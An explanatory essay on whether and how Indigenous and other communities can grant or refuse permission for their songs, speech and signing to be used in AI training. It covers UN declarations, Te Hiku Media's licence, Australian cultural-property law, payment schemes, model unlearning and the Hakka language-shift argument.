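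The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples a right to look after, control and develop their heritage. The right covers traditional knowledge, such as how to use a medicinal plant, and "traditional cultural expressions", such as songs, stories, dances and designs. They have the same right over intellectual property in these things, and states are supposed to take effective measures to protect these rights.

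Article 31 doesn't mention consent, but under Article 11 states should provide redress for cultural property that outsiders took without it. Article 10 rules out relocating people who haven't agreed to move, while Article 19 is worded less strongly. It has governments consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent to laws that affect them. Some governments take this to mean that they must sincerely seek consent but may go ahead without it, which would give communities a right to be consulted but not to block the law.

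The Declaration is not a treaty, and it addresses states, not companies. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it and endorsed it only later. It also leaves out most of the groups that chatbots imitate, such as speakers of Cockney or African American English, who have no comparable document.

### Principles and labels

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply similar ideas to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published them in 2019 in response to FAIR, an earlier set of principles that encourages scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A collection of Baegu lullabies with a good catalogue and free downloads could fully meet the FAIR standard even if nobody on Malaita knew it existed. Under CARE, its keepers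 would have to ask who gains from the collection and who decides what happens to it. CARE binds only organisations that adopt it or take money from a funder that requires it.

Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, provides labels that a community can adapt and attach to individual items, such as recordings or photographs, in somebody else's archive. The Passamaquoddy, whose homeland lies in Maine and New Brunswick, have used them on some of the oldest field recordings in the world, which Jesse Walter Fewkes made on wax cylinders in 1890. The Library of Congress holds the cylinders and put recordings from them online in 2018. Through the labels, the Passamaquoddy ask listeners to credit the community properly, to use the recordings for education and not to use them commercially.

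A label like that on "Rorogwela" might well have kept Jan Garbarek from calling it a pygmy lullaby. It would probably not have stopped Deep Forest, because a community can use a label to explain its wishes, but the label creates no legal duty to follow them. Software that collects audio for training may also copy the sound without the label. A developer could easily program it to skip labelled files, but the label doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

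### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that Peter-Lucas Jones runs, relied on a stronger tool, possession of its own archive. It is based in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and serves five tribes. The archive contains decades of interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. Transcribing them by hand would have taken fluent speakers years, so Te Hiku decided to build a speech recogniser.

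A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with their text. In 2018 Te Hiku set up a website where people read Māori sentences aloud, and ran a competition between groups to contribute the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling more than 300 hours of speech. Because the website supplied the sentences, nobody had to transcribe the recordings. The readers also knew beforehand what the recordings were for, which is much closer to prior and informed consent than the way most training data is collected. According to Nvidia, which makes the chips Te Hiku used, by 2024 Te Hiku's recogniser transcribed Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, and speech that mixed Māori and English with 82 per cent.

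Te Hiku shares its data under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named from *kaitiaki*, the Māori word for a guardian. It doesn't claim to own the recordings. Anyone who wants them has to ask, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass the benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku therefore kept the recordings out of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, where anyone could have used them for any purpose. It also turned down a company that wanted to buy Māori speech data.

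Supporters of open data can object that this slows down other researchers, perhaps including Māori ones. Te Hiku answers that open data mostly helps those who already have computers and engineers. New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and Te Hiku did not want foreign companies to sell the language back to those children's descendants. This is a persuasive argument against selling the language, but a less persuasive one for restricting a university student with a good idea and no money. The licence at least gives her somebody to ask for permission.

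The licence binds only people who need Te Hiku's recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its researchers listed 1,381 of those hours as Māori, but the figure is rough because software had identified the languages, and much of the audio labelled Welsh was in English. Te Hiku's staff called Whisper a case study in colonisation, but they could not refuse access to audio that OpenAI had found elsewhere. In 2026 Jones, who still ran Te Hiku, criticised the AI-generated presenter Jarren. No licence for recordings could have prevented Jarren either, because his creator didn't need any particular Aboriginal person's voice.

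### New Zealand Sign Language

Signers have even less chance of keeping their language out of training data. Signing uses the hands, face and body, so any useful video of a signer also shows who she is. Deaf people who post videos for one another are therefore also publishing training data that shows their faces.

Dalton-Reedy (2026) reports in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* that the board promoting the language does not accept posting a video as consent. "Public visibility does not mean people have consented" to the use of their language, image, movement or biometric data for AI training, research, testing or commercial purposes, the board said in a statement. The board does not oppose AI itself and thinks it could improve access to information and services. It wants Deaf people, including Turi Māori (Deaf Māori), to be involved in development, and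 human experts to stay central in hospitals and courts.

Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the board, also worries that an avatar could take pupils from the many Deaf people who earn their living by teaching the language. Rāhera Turner, who chairs a Māori Deaf-led advisory group, has seen AI-generated signs and found them unnatural and lacking in *wairua*, or spirit. She told Dalton-Reedy that people making up signs puts her community at risk. A learner who picks up an invented sign from an avatar may have no Deaf friend to correct it.

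About 25,000 people in New Zealand use New Zealand Sign Language, according to the 2023 census, though not all of them are Deaf. Schools discouraged Deaf children from signing for much of the last century, and the language became official only in 2006. Turner connects the two histories when she says that people feel so much has already been taken from them. The case also shows that a test based on Indigenous status is too narrow. Article 31 doesn't cover a Deaf New Zealander of Scottish descent, though she has much the same complaint about an avatar as her Māori neighbour.

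### What Australian law protects

Australia's government has promised a specific right over Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) but has not yet created it. ICIP is the Australian term for what the UN calls traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions. Arts Law's *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP)*, a guide from a legal centre for artists, explains that Australian law does not recognise ICIP rights as such, so communities have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

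Copyright, the obvious legal tool, fits badly. It protects a particular painting but not its general style or the story behind it, and it may protect a dictionary of a traditional language but not the language. It is also based on individual authorship and eventually expires, whereas a clan's responsibility for a design is collective and has no end date. A federal court faced this problem in 1998, after a company printed a painting by the Ganalbingu artist John Bulun Bulun on fabric. The judge accepted that Bulun Bulun owed his people a duty to protect the painting's ritual knowledge, but not that they co-owned the copyright.

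Confidentiality law has protected a community's secrets at least once. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men won a court order against the sale in the Northern Territory of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford, because it revealed secrets that elders had told him in confidence decades earlier. The same reasoning might help a community that found sacred material in a dataset, but it would do little to protect a lullaby or anything else that people sing in front of strangers.

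Consumer law can stop a business from wrongly suggesting that it has a connection with traditional owners or a licence from them. If a museum in Sydney exhibited an invented Aboriginal grandmother instead of a Baegu one, with no label, and visitors thought her community had approved her, the community might have a case. It probably wouldn't if a label made clear that no Aboriginal people took part. *Indigenous Knowledge and Design* similarly describes the law as covering copyright infringement and false claims about origin, but not the use of a culture without consent.

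*Stand-alone legislation for Indigenous Knowledge* (2022), from IP Australia, the agency that administers patents and trade marks, set out a proposal for a new right recognising communal ownership to fill the gap. In 2023 the Australian Government promised separate legislation. It has since set aside 13.4 million Australian dollars over four years, appointed an expert group of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and held meetings around the country. However, its *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* still describes the government as "exploring legislative options". The first stage of the work concerns fake art and souvenirs. Several other countries, including Peru and the Philippines, have separate laws on traditional or Indigenous knowledge.

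### Payment or permission?

Australia's debate about AI has moved towards payment. A parliamentary committee on AI reported on 24 November 2026 with more than 40 recommendations. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, reports that the committee wants the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid when companies train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It also recommends openness about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, none of this is law yet. The committee did not explain how a payment scheme would work, and the government expects to publish a draft bill in early 2027.

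Four days before the report, the firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a possible class action against AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that the two approaches conflict. A payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead if the company pays, while the lawsuit would argue that it should not have happened without consent. Legal scholars usually describe this difference in terms from a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take something until the owner agrees to a price, while under a *liability rule*, anyone may take it and pay what a court or government thinks it is worth.

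The government has ruled out letting companies mine text and data without permission, and in September it preferred voluntary licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026). By November it was apparently considering other options too. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an industry group, wrote to the prime minister about two that it opposes, statutory licensing and extended collective licensing. A statutory licence is a liability rule, since the law sets the terms and the owner can't refuse. Under extended collective licensing, a society's agreement with a company also covers creators who never joined the society, usually unless they opt out. The government was also considering exempting music from any change, according to The Point's *'A tax haven for cultural content'* (2026), which cites the *Australian Financial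 Review*.

A community that wants to refuse has reason to be wary of compulsory-fee schemes. Suppose an anthropologist published a clan's creation story in 1955. The anthropologist's heirs or publisher probably own the copyright in the book, so they would receive the fee. Even if the scheme worked as intended, the clan would receive nothing and have no say. Under a property rule, which requires the owner's permission, the copyright owner could refuse but the clan still couldn't. Paying copyright owners or requiring their permission wouldn't protect custodians unless the law first recognised that custodians have something to protect.

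International law offers communities no quick solution. A committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, copyright and trade marks, has discussed traditional knowledge and folklore since 2001. In May 2024 the organisation's members finalised a treaty on genetic resources and the knowledge associated with them. It will require patent applicants to disclose, for example, which people's knowledge of a medicinal plant an invention is based on, but it doesn't cover songs or stories. The committee had spent years drafting a separate text on traditional cultural expressions but had not reached agreement when the treaty was finalised. Governments have disagreed about whether such an agreement should be binding and how far it should apply to material that is already public. Practice Source's *2024 Francis Gurry Lecture in Intellectual Property* (2024), which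 announces a talk by the Indigenous lawyer Terri Janke, leaves open whether the new treaty will also affect how cultural expressions are protected.

### What permission could cover

Until the law changes, contracts are the most practical way to grant permission with limits. They bind only the people who sign them, but they can include almost any condition. In the Arts Law guide's example, a manufacturer that wants to print a traditional motif on a T-shirt should get the community's consent first, keep within that consent, leave out anything secret or offensive, share the profits and put a credit on the label.

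Most of this carries over to a language model, but staying within what the community agreed to is harder. A T-shirt company knows which motif it is printing, whereas a developer that trains a model on a community's stories cannot list what the model will later say in that community's voice. Permission to train would therefore be, in effect, permission for an unknown number of future performances. It makes more sense to ask for permission separately at each stage. A village on Malaita with 500 recordings of its own singers might answer like this.

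| Stage | The village might allow | It might refuse | How it could enforce this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies of named songs | Recordings of funerals | Keep the originals and hand over only what it chooses |
| Training | A model that transcribes speech | A model that generates singing | A contract with a right to inspect training records |
| Persona use | A storyteller for the local school | A "Baegu grandmother" for any user | Instructions and filters that the company must maintain |
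| Sale | Free use by schools and clinics | Advertisements, or resale to another company | A ban on transfer and a share of any income |
| Withdrawal | Use for five years, then a new decision | A permanent licence | Deletion of files and a deadline for retiring the model |

Nobody separated these stages in the Deep Forest affair, so the producers could stretch Zemp's agreement about one disc to cover another singer, whose voice ended up in a shampoo commercial. The equivalent with a model would be a speech recogniser built for a clinic and turned into a voice for sale two years later.

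Funders can also require people to follow a community's conditions. Creative Australia, the government's arts agency, publishes protocols for using First Nations culture, and artists it funds may have to follow them. A government could attach similar terms to public money for AI, though companies that don't need the money could avoid them.

### Why withdrawal is hard

Zemp's publisher could have demanded that Deep Forest stop pressing the album. Stopping a model from using what it has learned is harder. During training, each recording slightly changed the model's internal numbers, and later examples changed the same numbers again. Deleting the original files doesn't change those numbers.

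The sure way to undo the recordings' effect on a model is to retrain it without them, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Computer scientists have looked for cheaper methods. One idea is to divide the training data into parts, train a separate small model on each and combine their answers. If somebody withdraws a recording, the developer retrains only the small model that learned from it.

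How well this works depends on where the recordings are. Suppose the developer uses 100 equal parts and scatters the village's 500 recordings among them at random. The chance that a given part contains none of them is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{500} \approx 0.007$$

so on average less than one part in the hundred escapes retraining, and withdrawal saves almost nothing. If the developer had kept all 500 recordings together, it would have to retrain just one part. The decision that makes withdrawal possible therefore comes before training, when the village may not have thought about leaving. In practice, developers seldom build large language models in separate parts, because a single model trained on everything usually performs better.

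An add-on like the one Peter and Devlin propose solves the problem more neatly, because the shared model never learns from the village's recordings and the developer can delete the add-on in a second. Other methods try to make a finished model forget particular material by adjusting it further. Researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten material by giving such a model a little more training, so a community shouldn't accept a promise that its material has been forgotten without a test. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

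Even a perfect deletion of its recordings might disappoint the village, because the model can still imitate the group's manner if other people's recordings of Baegu singing remain in the training data. Withdrawing the voice is a separate request, and the company would have to meet it by blocking the persona, either by training the model to decline or by filtering its output. Users can sometimes get round such blocks, but the company would no longer be offering the persona to everyone. A sensible contract would therefore set one deadline for switching off the persona, which can be days, and another for leaving the recordings out of the next model, which might be a year.

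### When nobody can consent

Few cultures have anyone who could sign such a contract, and this is the most common objection to the idea. No one can sign for all speakers of African American English, and no Baegu authority licenses lullabies. But a smaller group can give permission for the material it holds. Te Hiku didn't need to represent all Māori, because it asked 2,500 people about their own recordings and set terms for the collection it looked after. A choir, a family or a church could also ask its members and set terms for its own collection.

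This doesn't help with a voice that a model has learned from millions of strangers' posts, because no one can grant permission for it. Treating the lack of permission as a refusal would leave the Black novelist without help with her dialogue. For widely shared ways of speaking, a company can still consult many people, avoid misrepresentation and keep out material that has named custodians, but it would be dishonest to call the result consent.

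A second objection is that refusal comes too late, since models have already learned from nearly everything on the open internet. This is mostly right for public text, but much of the best material isn't online. Interviews with elders sit in radio stations and university basements, and a developer whose model has only a few dozen recordings of a tradition will need them to improve it. This gives the people who hold those archives bargaining power, which they lose once they upload everything. Developers also keep training new models, so a refusal that comes too late for this year's model may still affect the next one.

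Respecting refusals can also put companies at a disadvantage. If one developer leaves out a community's recordings and a competitor uses copies, the competitor has the better product. A contract can't fix this, which is probably the best practical argument for a law that applies to everyone.

### Hakka and the cost of refusing

Refusing permission can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The Hakka are a Han Chinese people with their own language, and many of them in Taiwan have shifted to other languages. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, uses their case to explain how AI might speed up such a shift. Suppose a woman prefers to write in Hakka, but her assistant makes mistakes in it and works smoothly in Mandarin. After correcting it repeatedly, she switches to Mandarin. If enough people do this, they write less Hakka, the next model has less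 of it to learn from, and the gap in quality between the two languages widens.

A community that kept all its recordings from developers could set off the same process itself. But better support is also risky, because a model may learn one standard variety of Hakka and gradually correct other dialects into it. A grandmother's message might then be clear but no longer sound as if she came from her village. Chang cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which AI rewriting kept the core content but reduced variation and weakened clues to the writers' identities.

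The argument is conceptual and offers eight propositions for others to test. Nobody has yet measured how many Hakka speakers switch languages because a chatbot handles Hakka poorly, and families, schools and employers probably matter much more. But the mechanism is plausible, which is enough to show that refusing permission is not automatically the safe choice.

Chang wants communities to decide who may collect material, which uses are acceptable, who corrects mistakes and whether anyone may reuse the data or the model's output. Chang doesn't think supplying recordings or checking a finished product is enough. A community with this authority could give partial permission. For example, a Hakka organisation could release recordings for dictation and translation, insist on several dialects, refuse an all-purpose "Hakka grandmother" and review the agreement after three years. Te Hiku shows that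 a community organisation can refuse outside companies and still provide the service, but it had engineers, an archive and thousands of willing readers. A community with 300 elderly speakers and no broadcaster may have to choose between a company's terms and no speech recogniser.
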